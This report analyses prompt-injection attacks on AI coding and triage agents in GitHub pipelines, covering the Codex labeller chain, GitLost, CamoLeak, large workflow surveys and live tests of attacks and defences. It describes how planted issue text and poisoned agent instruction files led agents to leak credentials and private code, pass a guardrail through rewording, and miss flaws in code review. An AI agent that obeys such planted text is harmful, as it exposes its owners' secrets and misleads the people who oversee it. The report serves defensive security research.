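OpenAI's case began with the issue labeller in its Codex repository, which read each new issue and suggested labels for it. Wang and colleagues used this labeller as their main example. A copy of the *Issue Labeler* workflow from April 2026 shows that any GitHub user could start it. The repository token for the labelling job could read the code but not change it.

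The labeller needed only to return a few words, but OpenAI ran it on a coding agent that could also run commands inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* page recommends the tool for reviewing code, preparing releases and applying changes, which are much bigger tasks than labelling.

On 11 November 2026, two researchers at the security company Depi described an attack that started in Codex's labeller workflow (Worty and Madder, 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*). They say that Depi's scanning product had flagged the workflow, but customers who saw the alert assumed it was a false positive because they could not believe that Codex would be vulnerable. The researchers then looked for a way to get from the labeller to the official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

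The article's opening is emphatic. It says that the flaw let the researchers gain control over the pipeline that publishes the package, and adds that this was "not a test environment". A few paragraphs later, it calls the same discovery "a potential path" to compromising the package. The second description fits the evidence better. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, separates what Depi carried out from what it only described:

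| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection through an issue | The agent ran the researchers' commands in Depi's test environment |
| Sandbox escape | Worked in the test environment, with a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's |
| Theft of tokens from the runner's memory | Worked in the test environment |
| Build-cache poisoning | Described as the next step, but dependent on the workflow's permissions |
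| A fake release, leading to publication on npm | Described, with no malicious version published |

The biggest doubt about the attack chain is whether Depi's sandbox escape, an early step, would work against OpenAI's public workflow. That workflow gave the agent a read-only sandbox, whereas Depi tested the escape in one that let the agent write to its working folder. The escape might also work in a read-only sandbox, but no one has shown that it does.

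Build-cache poisoning, which probably let the attacker into Cline's release workflow, had also become harder. In June 2026 GitHub restricted the ability of workflows started by untrusted events to write to the cache, so Depi's method was less likely to work in November than before the change.

If the whole chain did work, the resulting release would have been harder to detect than the Cline release. OpenAI publishes Codex through trusted publishing, and Depi planned to publish under the identity of OpenAI's own pipeline, so the release might well have carried a signed record. The Cline release lacked one, which helped expose it.

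### How the two reports on the labeller relate

Wang and colleagues had reported the same workflow to OpenAI before their paper appeared in May 2026. The paper lists the report as "Acknowledged", while most of the other projects that replied are listed as "Fixed". Worty and Madder wrote in November that they had started working together six months earlier and that this was their first joint operation. That dates their work to about May or later, so the academic report almost certainly came first. The two teams seem to have found the workflow independently, since Depi's discovery began with an alert from its own product.

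The reports describe the same entry point but very different consequences. Wang and colleagues showed that a stranger could influence what the agent did with its permitted tools and which labels the project applied, but they explicitly excluded sandbox escapes and cache poisoning from their study. Because the labeller had a read-only token, the influence they demonstrated may have looked like a minor problem, which could be why OpenAI acknowledged the report without an immediate fix. Depi asked what else an attacker could reach from the same runner.

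The surrounding dates indicate that OpenAI fixed its labeller workflow between about May and mid-November 2026. The paper lists the workflow's status as "Acknowledged", which is weak evidence that it was still open in May, because the paper gives a Google workflow the same status and says elsewhere that Google has fixed it. Depi's later work is better evidence that OpenAI's workflow remained exposed. Antipov had reported by 15 November that OpenAI had corrected it.

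Depi submitted its findings through Bugcrowd, a bug-reporting platform for companies, and OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish. The initial reward was $1,000, and the final assessment was still pending when Antipov wrote. The chain had no CVE number or published severity score. Codex users did not need to install anything because the flaw was in OpenAI's workflow.

OpenAI replaced the agent with an ordinary request to a model that has no tools for running commands, a more thorough fix than most in earlier cases. A stranger may still be able to get the model to choose the wrong labels, but the model can no longer run anything on the machine that holds the tokens.

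## Disclosed flaws that leaked private code

An attacker who misleads an agent may want to read confidential code rather than control a release. A company can't take back copied source code the way it can cancel a stolen token. Private repositories may also contain passwords, cloud keys and notes on unfixed security holes.

Researchers demonstrated leaks of this kind in three developer assistants in 2025. In July 2026, a fourth demonstration, GitLost, showed the same kind of leak in an agent that ran unattended in a pipeline, so no developer had to prompt it.

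### How GitLost worked

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a task in plain language and have an AI agent carry it out in GitHub Actions. GitHub (2026) opened it to public preview on 11 June and lists issue triage among its uses.

On 6 July Noma Security published its attack. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

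Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and worded it as a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files (project introductions) from a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a public comment.

Levi writes that an attacker would need no coding skills, access or credentials, and would only have to open an issue and wait. This is true of projects that assign new issues automatically. If a maintainer assigned them by hand, the maintainer might spot the attack, though the request looked innocent. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

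The planted instructions seem to have been in plain view among other requests, unlike the HTML comments in some earlier attacks, although InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes them as concealed. The agent posted the file where any maintainer could see it, though Levi calls the leak silent.

GitLost is a demonstration in which Noma used its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). Levi's phrase about a vulnerable workflow that Noma "discovered" could wrongly suggest that the company had found a customer's exposed agent. Noma also knew its private repository's name. An outsider might not, although an agent that can read a whole organisation could probably find it. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos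 via Issues*, wrote in September that nobody had reported a confirmed attack.

### Why access across the organisation was decisive

By default, an agent in Agentic Workflows can read the repository it runs in and any public repository. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that a customer must add another credential for the agent to read other private repositories.

Noma's issue exposed private code only because that credential gave the agent access beyond the public repository where it was working. Without the credential, a stranger who took full control of the agent's replies could have made it repeat only what anyone could already read.

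Teams have good reasons to grant this access. A bug reported in a public project may come from a private component, which an agent must be able to see to explain the bug. GitHub's announcement quotes a customer at the car retailer Carvana who values the ability to make changes "that span multiple repositories".

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between the scope of an agent's permissions and the source of its input. The organisation grants access for its own work, but the agent uses that access while reading text from the public. Because the agent can also post comments, it meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

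Customers can easily grant the agent more access than its task needs. When they create the extra credential, GitHub lets them choose either selected repositories or all repositories. A separate setting can limit which repositories the agent may use, but without it, the agent can read everything the credential covers.

### What the guardrails did

Expert Insights reports that Copilot refused the planted instruction when it appeared by itself. Levi tried variations and found that adding one ordinary word made the model comply, apparently because it then treated the instruction as a continuation of its existing task.

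Many headlines focused on that word, but blocking it would achieve little because an attacker can try others. Cross writes that agents running on Claude would also follow such instructions, but the test that Expert Insights describes used Copilot.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes two safeguards beyond the model itself. The product keeps credentials away from the agent, and it checks the agent's output before publishing it. These measures address the credential thefts described earlier but did little here. The agent didn't need to hold the credential, because a separate tool used it to read files for the agent. The workflow allowed comments, and a README would normally contain nothing a secrets filter would catch.

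Nothing checked whether text bound for a public page had come from a private repository. GitHub evidently knew that this mattered. In March, four months before Noma published, it said that "in the coming months" it would add controls based on whether repositories were public or private.

### How GitHub responded

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note when the story broke and did not respond to questions from The Register.

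Kiteworks reports in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards, but it doesn't say what changed. Kiteworks also reports Noma's view that the underlying design flaw remains.

According to GitHub's current documentation, the agent by default receives only content that meets a minimum level of trust when it works in public repositories. This should exclude most strangers' issues and could block this attack. It is unclear whether the default was in force when Noma ran its test. A project that wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports would have to relax this default.

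GitHub could prevent this leak in code, for example by stopping an agent from posting publicly once it has read a private repository. This would block some legitimate replies, but it would work even if the model were completely fooled. The Next Web reports Noma's view that the flaw "cannot be fixed in code", which is fair for prompt injection in general but too pessimistic about this leak.

### The earlier leaks of 2025

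The three assistants in the 2025 cases responded to developers' requests, so an attacker had to wait for a developer to make one. The table compares these cases with GitLost.

| Case | Who placed the text | Whose access the agent used | How the data left | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | An outsider, in a public issue | The developer's | A public pull request | GitHub later added a scan for credentials |
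| GitLab Duo | An outsider, in a hidden comment | The developer's | An image in the reply | GitLab fixed how Duo displayed replies |
| CamoLeak | An outsider, in a hidden comment | The developer's | Images in the reply | GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat |
| GitLost | An outsider, in a public issue | The workflow's | A public comment | GitHub reportedly updated its documentation |

The GitHub MCP server is an official tool that connects an AI assistant to a developer's GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. In the demonstration, a developer asked an assistant to review the open issues on a public project. One issue led the assistant to collect information from the developer's private repositories and publish it in a pull request, as BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository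 data* recounts.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, calls this a critical vulnerability. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Invariant's researchers said the problem was architectural, not a flaw in the server's code. A developer who checked every action could have stopped the leak, but the researchers suspected that many people tell the assistant to stop asking for approval.

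akhilesharora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no CVE for the problem and no reply from GitHub. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning data that the server sends to or receives from public repositories for credentials. This protects keys and passwords, but ordinary source code would pass through.

In the GitHub MCP case, more than a year before GitLost, Invariant Labs demonstrated a prompt injection that manipulated what an agent did with its permissions. This also weakens Levi's claim that GitLost differs from earlier prompt injections, which Levi says mainly manipulated what an agent said.

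Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found the other two flaws. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* shows that a hidden comment could make Duo, GitLab's built-in assistant, reveal private code. Willison, in a piece with the same title, says the data is sent out by a familiar method. The assistant puts an image in its reply, and when the developer's browser loads it from an outside server, the request carries the stolen data.

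The Duo flaw was partly an ordinary web security problem in how the assistant displayed its replies, which GitLab could fix. But Duo followed the hidden comment because it is a language model, and Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* notes that this risk remains. The article is therefore only partly right when it argues that the flaw had little to do with AI.

CamoLeak used a similar route to leak data through Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for questions about code. GitHub passes outside images through its own service, Camo, which should have made such leaks harder, but Mayraz found a way to send data out through it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Mayraz extracted cloud keys and details of unfixed vulnerabilities from private repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private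 Repositories*.

A researcher demonstrated this method, although the headline of Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) implies that criminals had used it. Mayraz reported the flaw in June 2025. MintMCP dates GitHub's fix to 14 August, nearly two months before the public disclosure on 8 October.

### Product flaw or granted permission

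The GitLab Duo and CamoLeak cases clearly involved product flaws. The developers had only asked a question and had no reason to expect that displaying the answer would send their code elsewhere. GitLab and GitHub could block those leaks without removing anything essential. The other two cases are harder to classify because the data leaked through pull requests and comments, which the agents needed for legitimate work.

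Wing Security's *GitLost isn’t a bug but it is your problem* attributes the leak to permissions, arguing that the attacker broke no software and only got an agent to use access it already had. Kiteworks adds that an agent sorting one issue does not need to read every private repository, and that organisations grant broad access because it is less work than setting limits for each task. GitHub's defaults support this argument, since a leak like GitLost was possible only after a customer added a credential.

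But Kiteworks goes too far in claiming that the agent did only what it was authorised to do. A customer who lets an agent read private code and answer public questions has not agreed to let it publish that code whenever a stranger asks. The customer approved each permission separately, and GitHub's product had no reliable way to stop the agent from combining them.

Levi therefore blames the system for failing to separate its operator's instructions from untrusted text. GitHub was also better placed than its customers to prevent the leak, because it hosts both the private repository and the public page and knows which is which. It advertises Agentic Workflows as "safe by default" and names private data and untrusted content among the things that make an agent dangerous, so customers could reasonably have expected it to guard against that combination.

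Expert Insights describes GitLost as a combination of an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording, which seems the fairest account. The customer's choice of permissions determined how much could leak, and GitHub's design allowed the leak. Customers can fix their part immediately by limiting the agent's credential to the repositories a task needs, or by keeping agents with wider access away from public issues.

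Agents can also expose private material without an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had made public on GitHub. Glow blames coding agents that attached screenshots to proposed changes. Unlike the four demonstrations, this was a real loss of confidential material. Nobody had planted instructions, so a filter for them would not have prevented it.

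## How many public workflows are exposed

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a survey of 13,392 public workflows from 10,792 repositories. They judged 496 of the workflows, or about 3.7 percent, exploitable. The survey is much broader than Aikido's count of at least five affected Fortune 500 companies and the individual flaws that other researchers disclosed, which give little idea of how common the problem is.

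That is a reasonable first estimate of how many workflows had an unsafe design. It is less reliable as an estimate of how many a stranger could have used to do serious harm, because the researchers confirmed their findings by reading workflow files, not by attacking live projects.

### How the scan traced outsiders' text

The team collected 1,035 actions (ready-made components that workflows call), mostly from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace. They then searched GitHub for workflows that used these actions, excluding forks.

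Their tool, TaintAWI, uses taint analysis, a standard way to follow untrusted data through a program without running it. The tool marks as tainted every field an outsider can control, such as the text of an issue or the name of a branch. It then follows the mark wherever the workflow copies that field, including from one job to the next. It raises an alert if the mark reaches a sensitive point and no check along the way would have blocked the outsider.

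Wang and colleagues call the flaw agentic workflow injection and divide it into two patterns. In one, prompt-to-agent injection, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that can use tools, and the agent's use of those tools causes the harm. Cline's triage agent had this form of the flaw.

In prompt-to-script injection, a model's answer passes into a later script that acts on it. One of GitHub's official workflow templates had this flaw. It used a model to summarise each new issue, then inserted the summary into a script that held a token with write access to issues. An outsider who could influence the summary's wording might have been able to run code on the runner.

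Conventional scanners cannot trace tainted data through a model, because the model writes new text instead of copying its input. TaintAWI therefore treats the whole answer as tainted if the prompt is. Without this assumption, it would have found only 103 of the 496 cases. Four other scanners each found between 66 and 78 of them, none of which were prompt-to-script cases. But the assumption is deliberately cautious, and TaintAWI does not test whether a model would write the answer an attacker needs.

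### From alerts to fixes

| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 13,392 |
| TaintAWI raised an alert | 519 |
| Judged exploitable after manual review | 496 |
| Previously unknown | 343 |
| Prioritised for disclosure | 187 |
| Formally reported | 85 |
| Maintainers responded | 26 |
| Accepted or fixed | 24 |

Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 exploitable workflows, but these were still unfixed when the team checked. Of the 343 new cases, the team prioritized those in repositories that had at least one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156, almost a third of the workflows the study counts as exploitable, were in repositories with neither, and many of them may never have run.

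The fall from 187 to 85, by contrast, occurred because 102 cases were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability. The team asked their maintainers to set one up and withheld the technical details in the meantime.

The 24 acceptances and fixes are good evidence that the tool finds problems maintainers take seriously. Two of the fixed flaws have CVE numbers, one in the medical imaging tool nnU-Net and one in XTuner, which developers use to train language models. The other two responses, about OpenAI's Codex labeller and an example workflow from Google, only acknowledged the report. However, 24 out of 26 is not a fair measure of accuracy, because a maintainer who thought a report was wrong could have ignored it.

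The 26 responses came from 23 repositories, which together have more than 130,000 stars. Codex alone accounts for about 75,000 of these, while ten of the repositories have fewer than ten stars each. The study also cites a total of 421,098 stars for all 440 repositories with exploitable workflows as a sign that the flaw affects active projects. Some of them clearly are active, but a few famous projects can account for nearly all of a total like that.

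### Which workflows were exposed

Attackers could get in through an issue's title or body in 86.5 percent of the exploitable workflows, through a pull request's title or description in 10.1 percent, and through comments or reviews in 4.8 percent. Prompt-to-script injection affected 84.5 percent of the exploitable workflows, including 26 that had both patterns.

Most of the cases, 79.2 percent, used a single action, GitHub's ai-inference. Dividing the study's count of exploitable workflows by its count of all workflows that use each action shows how uneven the risk was:

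| Action | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share | Built-in check on who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The overall figure of 3.7 percent is a poor estimate for most workflows because the rate varied widely by action. Almost half of the workflows that used ai-inference were exploitable, compared with about one in 400 of those that used Claude Code Action.

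Part of the ai-inference figure comes from workflows copied from a template. GitHub corrected its summary template in late February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 alerts came from workflows that still used the old version. Unlike an action, a copied workflow doesn't change until its owner edits it.

More than 100 projects used Google's example workflow or a close variant. Its final script checked that the model had chosen valid labels, but not that it was applying them to an issue it had been asked to sort. An attacker could therefore have used a malicious issue to change the labels on someone else's issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after the team reported the flaw.

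The study counts a workflow as exploitable whether an attacker could cause a wrong label, which is a nuisance, or run code on a machine that holds credentials, which can be the start of a compromise. An attacker could influence an operation on GitHub, such as labelling or commenting, in 78.8 percent of cases, and the running of commands or other tools in 61.9 percent, with some cases falling into both categories. The study does not report how many of the workflows could have given an attacker a publish token, so its figures do not show how many projects risked an unauthorised release like Cline's.

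### How many had a guard

TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a sensitive point. Of these, 362 had an effective guard, meaning a check that stopped outsiders from starting the model. TaintAWI reported the other 519 as alerts. The study does not count an instruction to ignore prompt injection as a guard, since the model may not follow it.

Of the 362 protected workflows, 335 had a check that the action's maker had built in, while only 56 had one that the project had written itself (29 had both). Wang and colleagues argue from this that actions should restrict access by default, and their figures support that conclusion.

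Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that could be analysed offered any control over who could start them. The problem is smaller than that count suggests, partly because the marketplace category is loose and 301 of the actions did not use a language model. The 21 also include Claude Code Action and Codex Action, which between them appear in about 5,700 of the workflows.

A scan of workflow files can show that a guard is switched on, but not that it works. Until January 2026, Claude Code Action's check let any GitHub App through, so a scan before then would have missed workflows that an outsider could start.

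### What "exploitable" leaves open

Wang and colleagues reviewed all 519 of the tool's alerts by hand and rejected 23, which gives the tool a precision of 95.6 percent. That is the share of alerts they agreed with, not the share of attacks that would succeed. They assumed an attacker who could open issues, submit pull requests and post comments but could not change the workflow or read its secrets.

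Reading workflow files alone can overstate or understate exposure. An attack that looks possible from the file could still fail because the model refuses, the workflow is broken or a secret the attack needs is missing. Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks in live workflows and found that sandboxes and network rules stopped some that had looked possible. Another attack worked only because of where a standard GitHub component stored a credential, which the workflow file does not show.

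The study also missed some exposed workflows. The team checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised but TaintAWI had not, and found that 13 were real. If that rate held for all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed very roughly 65 to 190 cases, depending on how much the other scanners' alerts overlap. This estimate is probably too low, because none of those scanners tracks text through a model's answer, so they could not reveal missed cases of the most common kind.

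The low figure for Claude Code Action may leave out some workflows that were open to attack, because TaintAWI looks only for those that insert an outsider's text into a prompt. An agent can also fetch an issue with its own tools. Wang and colleagues recommend this method as safer, provided that the agent uses restricted commands, but Daelman found that opening Claude Code Action to outsiders was dangerous even when the workflow kept their text out of the prompt.

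The 3.7 percent figure also depends on which workflows the researchers counted. They included only workflows in public repositories that call a listed action by name. Companies' private repositories may be better or worse protected, though fewer strangers can submit text to them. Some of the listed actions use no language model, so the 13,392 workflows probably include some that prompt injection could not affect, and removing those would raise the percentage.

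### What later scans add

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 search of 196,938 active public repositories, which found coding agents in the current or past workflows of 6,345. It also reports that 85 percent of the agent workflows that start from an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them. This looks much better than the May study, in which 41 percent of workflows (362 of 881) were guarded.

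The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different sets of workflows. The May figure covers only workflows with a risky path, and ai-inference dominated the unguarded ones. Ogenrwot and colleagues analyzed 12 named coding agents, which did not include ai-inference. Both studies suggest that most projects running a full coding agent keep strangers from starting it. However, the later study does not trace where outsiders' text goes, so it can't be used to check the 3.7 percent figure.

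Ogenrwot and colleagues also found that only 19 percent of the workflows that start from an issue or comment explicitly set the permissions of their repository token. The rest accept the project's default. Only 55 percent of the 327 agent workflows that use the risky pull_request_target trigger restrict who can start them. The researchers warn that their automatic labels are suitable for exploring the data but are not a definitive security assessment.

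The researchers found that 73.9 percent of new agent workflows used a vendor's dedicated action in the second quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, that share had fallen to 42.1 percent, as more projects called an agent's command-line program directly or used GitHub Agentic Workflows. A search by action name, like the one in May, would now miss more than half of new agent workflows. A project that calls the command-line program also doesn't get the action's built-in check and has to write its own.

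The set of public agent workflows also changes quickly in other ways. In September, Isbarov and colleagues found nearly six times as many files mentioning Claude Code Action as the May study had, but the two counts used different methods, so probably only part of the difference is growth. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of repositories that adopt an agent workflow no longer have one a year later, so many of the 496 workflows may have disappeared without anyone fixing them.

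### How often attackers try

Exposure is much more common than known attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent would receive. It found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. Eleven of these came from one account and were meant to make agents star and follow its projects.

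Some of the 43 attacks were well prepared. Twenty-four addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually a triage agent, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have learned from the public workflow file. Attackers also favoured prominent projects, with 19 attacks aimed at repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, so a tiny project with an exploitable workflow may be in less danger than the May study's label implies.

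The true number of attacks is certainly higher than 43. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed the attempt on Cline, where the instructions were in an issue's title. It also covered only a small sample of comments.

Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five models with imitation tools. One small, fast model carried out eight of them at least in part, and the other four carried out none. Whether an exposed workflow can be exploited may therefore depend on which model its owner chose, and small models are a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

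At a follow-up check in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had already closed. An agent reviewing old issues could still read that text.

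## Controlled tests of attacks and defences

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to attack agents in real GitHub projects, which were created for the test and deleted afterwards. They found that most of the recent models refused hostile instructions in the text of a pull request, but many followed the same instructions when they appeared in an agent instruction file.

### How GitInject runs an attack

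For each run, GitInject creates a repository with a workflow, some code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a hostile issue or pull request through GitHub, waits for the agent to finish, records the result and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for the model use.

Eleven attacks were tested on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, whose agent ran on OpenAI's models. Some were designed to steal credentials or find out which private repositories the owner had. Others were designed to make an AI reviewer miss a flaw or to run up the owner's AI bill. Because some attacks applied to several agents, there were 23 combinations of attack and workflow, of which 15 succeeded against at least one model.

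Where an attack left a visible trace, such as a token in a public comment, a program checked the repository for it. Instructions in planted text cannot cause such a program to return a false verdict. A reviewer's failure to mention a flaw leaves no such trace, so an AI model judged those reviews and the researchers then checked every verdict by hand.

The researchers ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on. On GitHub, every attack either worked all five times or failed all five times.

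### Why simulated tests missed attacks that worked

Most research on prompt injection uses simulated tools. When the agent tries to open a file or run a command, the test program returns an invented result. Simulation is cheap and safe, but the agent can find only what the program's designers thought to include.

Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks with live results for the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack worked live in 14 of the 69.

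| Benchmark | Missed, of the 14 that worked live | False alarms, of the 55 that failed live |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71%) | 8 (15%) |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 |

The misses came from details of the runner. For example, GitHub's standard component for fetching code can leave a copy of the repository token on the runner's disk. A misled agent could find a working token there on a real runner, but the same search in a simulation could turn up nothing, and the benchmark would record a failed attack.

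AgentDojo's false alarms, by contrast, occurred because its simulation lacked two protections that the real runner had. On GitHub's machines, a sandbox hid some credentials and network rules blocked connections to outside servers, which would have stopped attacks that succeeded in the simulation.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results about 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than AgentDojo, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail. A benchmark can therefore match most live results without identifying any of the attacks that succeed.

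These miss rates are weak evidence about simulation in general. Six of the ten tasks the researchers chose were hard to simulate because they depended on things that exist only on a real runner. The benchmarks' designers did not build them for pipelines, and a simulation that included these details would presumably do better. The sample is also small, so AgentDojo's true miss rate on such attacks could plausibly be from 45 to 88 percent.

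Live testing also ruled out an attack that had at first appeared to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had suggested targeting an agent that repairs failing tests. The agent would trust a hostile error message and use its access to move a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because for pull requests from forks GitHub does not supply a piece of information the workflow needs. The researchers dropped the attack from their results, though it would probably have appeared as a severe flaw in a simulation.

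### The same instruction by two routes

The table shows how many attacks worked against each model, leaving out the attack on the owner's AI bill.

| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
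| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in ordinary text, but both attacks through an instruction file succeeded against seven. All three Gemini models refused to reveal the project's Gemini key when the instruction was in a pull request's description, but revealed it in every run when the same instruction was in a GEMINI.md file.

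The difference comes largely from the harness, which presents the file as the owner's guidance even though it came with the change under review. Anthropic's action instructs the model to always follow CLAUDE.md. Better training against hostile text in pull requests does not prevent this attack, because a model that ignored its project's instruction file would be much less useful.

The wording of the attacks does not seem to explain the result. For each route, the researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each, then tried every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions in instruction files worked, and all 20 in pull request text failed.

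Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly refused a real attacker's altered CLAUDE.md at ambient-code. But both file attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, so a maintainer cannot rely on a newer model to stop such attacks. Two attacks are too few to show that Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 would withstand a determined attacker.

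The attack that ran up the owner's AI bill worked even against Opus 4.7. It used a very long pull request to make the agent do a lot of work, without asking for anything a model would recognise as harmful. Each pull request cost the owner about $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the model refused. A hundred would cost at most $111, which would be only a nuisance for most projects.

The researchers repeated two attacks on Claude Code agents on GitLab and Hugging Face. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each site when delivered through an instruction file. Pull request text failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it made the agent leak a token in every run and approve a flawed change in one run out of five. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent trusted the pull request description as much as the project's guidance, but did not test this. They built the workflows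 on both sites themselves, so the results do not show that GitLab's or Hugging Face's own products have the problem.

### A reviewer that overlooked a flaw

The attacks on reviewers did not need a stolen credential or a command. In one, the pull request added a plausible security feature to stop other websites from sending requests in a user's name. The feature checked a secret value in a way that might let an attacker work out the secret by measuring how long each check took.

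The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file that placed this kind of flaw outside the reviewer's job. Claude trusted the file as the owner's policy, described the code's handling of the secret as appropriate, and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude found the flaw.

A maintainer would have seen a sensible review that found some problems, which could be more convincing than a bare approval. A leaked token at least appears somewhere, and GitHub can sometimes recognise it, but the only sign of this attack in the review was a missing remark. An attentive maintainer could still have noticed the new instruction file in the list of changes.

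### What the defences stopped

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting missing tests, to see how much useful work each defence would prevent. All nine attacks worked without any defence, so the table shows how much protection the defences provide when the model itself fails to resist an attack.

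| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the repository token off the runner's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
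| Token, tool and Markdown measures, and trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the disk is the easiest choice. It blocked three attacks without preventing any ordinary work, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it even for projects with no AI agent. It does not protect other pipeline credentials. In one attack that still succeeded, the agent recovered the Gemini key from a program running on the same machine.

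Restricting the agent's tools blocked all the tested credential thefts, but it also blocked one ordinary task that needed to run commands. It had no effect on the four attacks that targeted the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer can overlook a flaw without using any tools.

Removing Markdown files takes away the instruction files, but it also stops the agent from reviewing changes to the project's documentation. A fixed list of files to remove may also soon be out of date, because vendors keep adding ways to configure their agents. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, and Claude Code Action supports tools written in Python and TypeScript, though nobody has shown that an attacker can use either route.

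With all three measures in place, two attacks still worked. One used pull request text to win approval for a flawed change, and the other ran up the owner's bill. The researchers recommend using all three measures for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work.

Only the configurations that limited the agent to trusted authors blocked all nine attacks. Every attack came from an outsider, and these configurations do not review outsiders' pull requests, so the agent never started. For a public project, the loss of one task in five understates the harm, because the people who no longer get a review may be the ones the agent was meant to help. Even so, about 41 percent of the risky public workflows in the May 2026 survey had a guard against outsiders. The restriction would not protect against a hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

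Requiring a maintainer to approve each run is a similar compromise. It prevents every attack that the maintainer spots, but the agent is as exposed as before in any run that the maintainer approves.

The table's scoring is strict for agents that can advise but not merge. All nine attacks still counted as successes because the agent could leak a secret or write a misleading review. But it could no longer merge the hostile change itself, so a person had another chance to catch the flaw. How much that helps depends on whether the person does more than read the agent's verdict.

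### How far the results can be trusted

Five runs give only a rough idea of how reliable an attack is. An attack that failed all five times could still work up to 43 percent of the time, and one that succeeded all five times could work as little as 57 percent. The consistent results make such extremes less likely than for a single test. Still, "resisted" means only that a particular attack failed in those runs.

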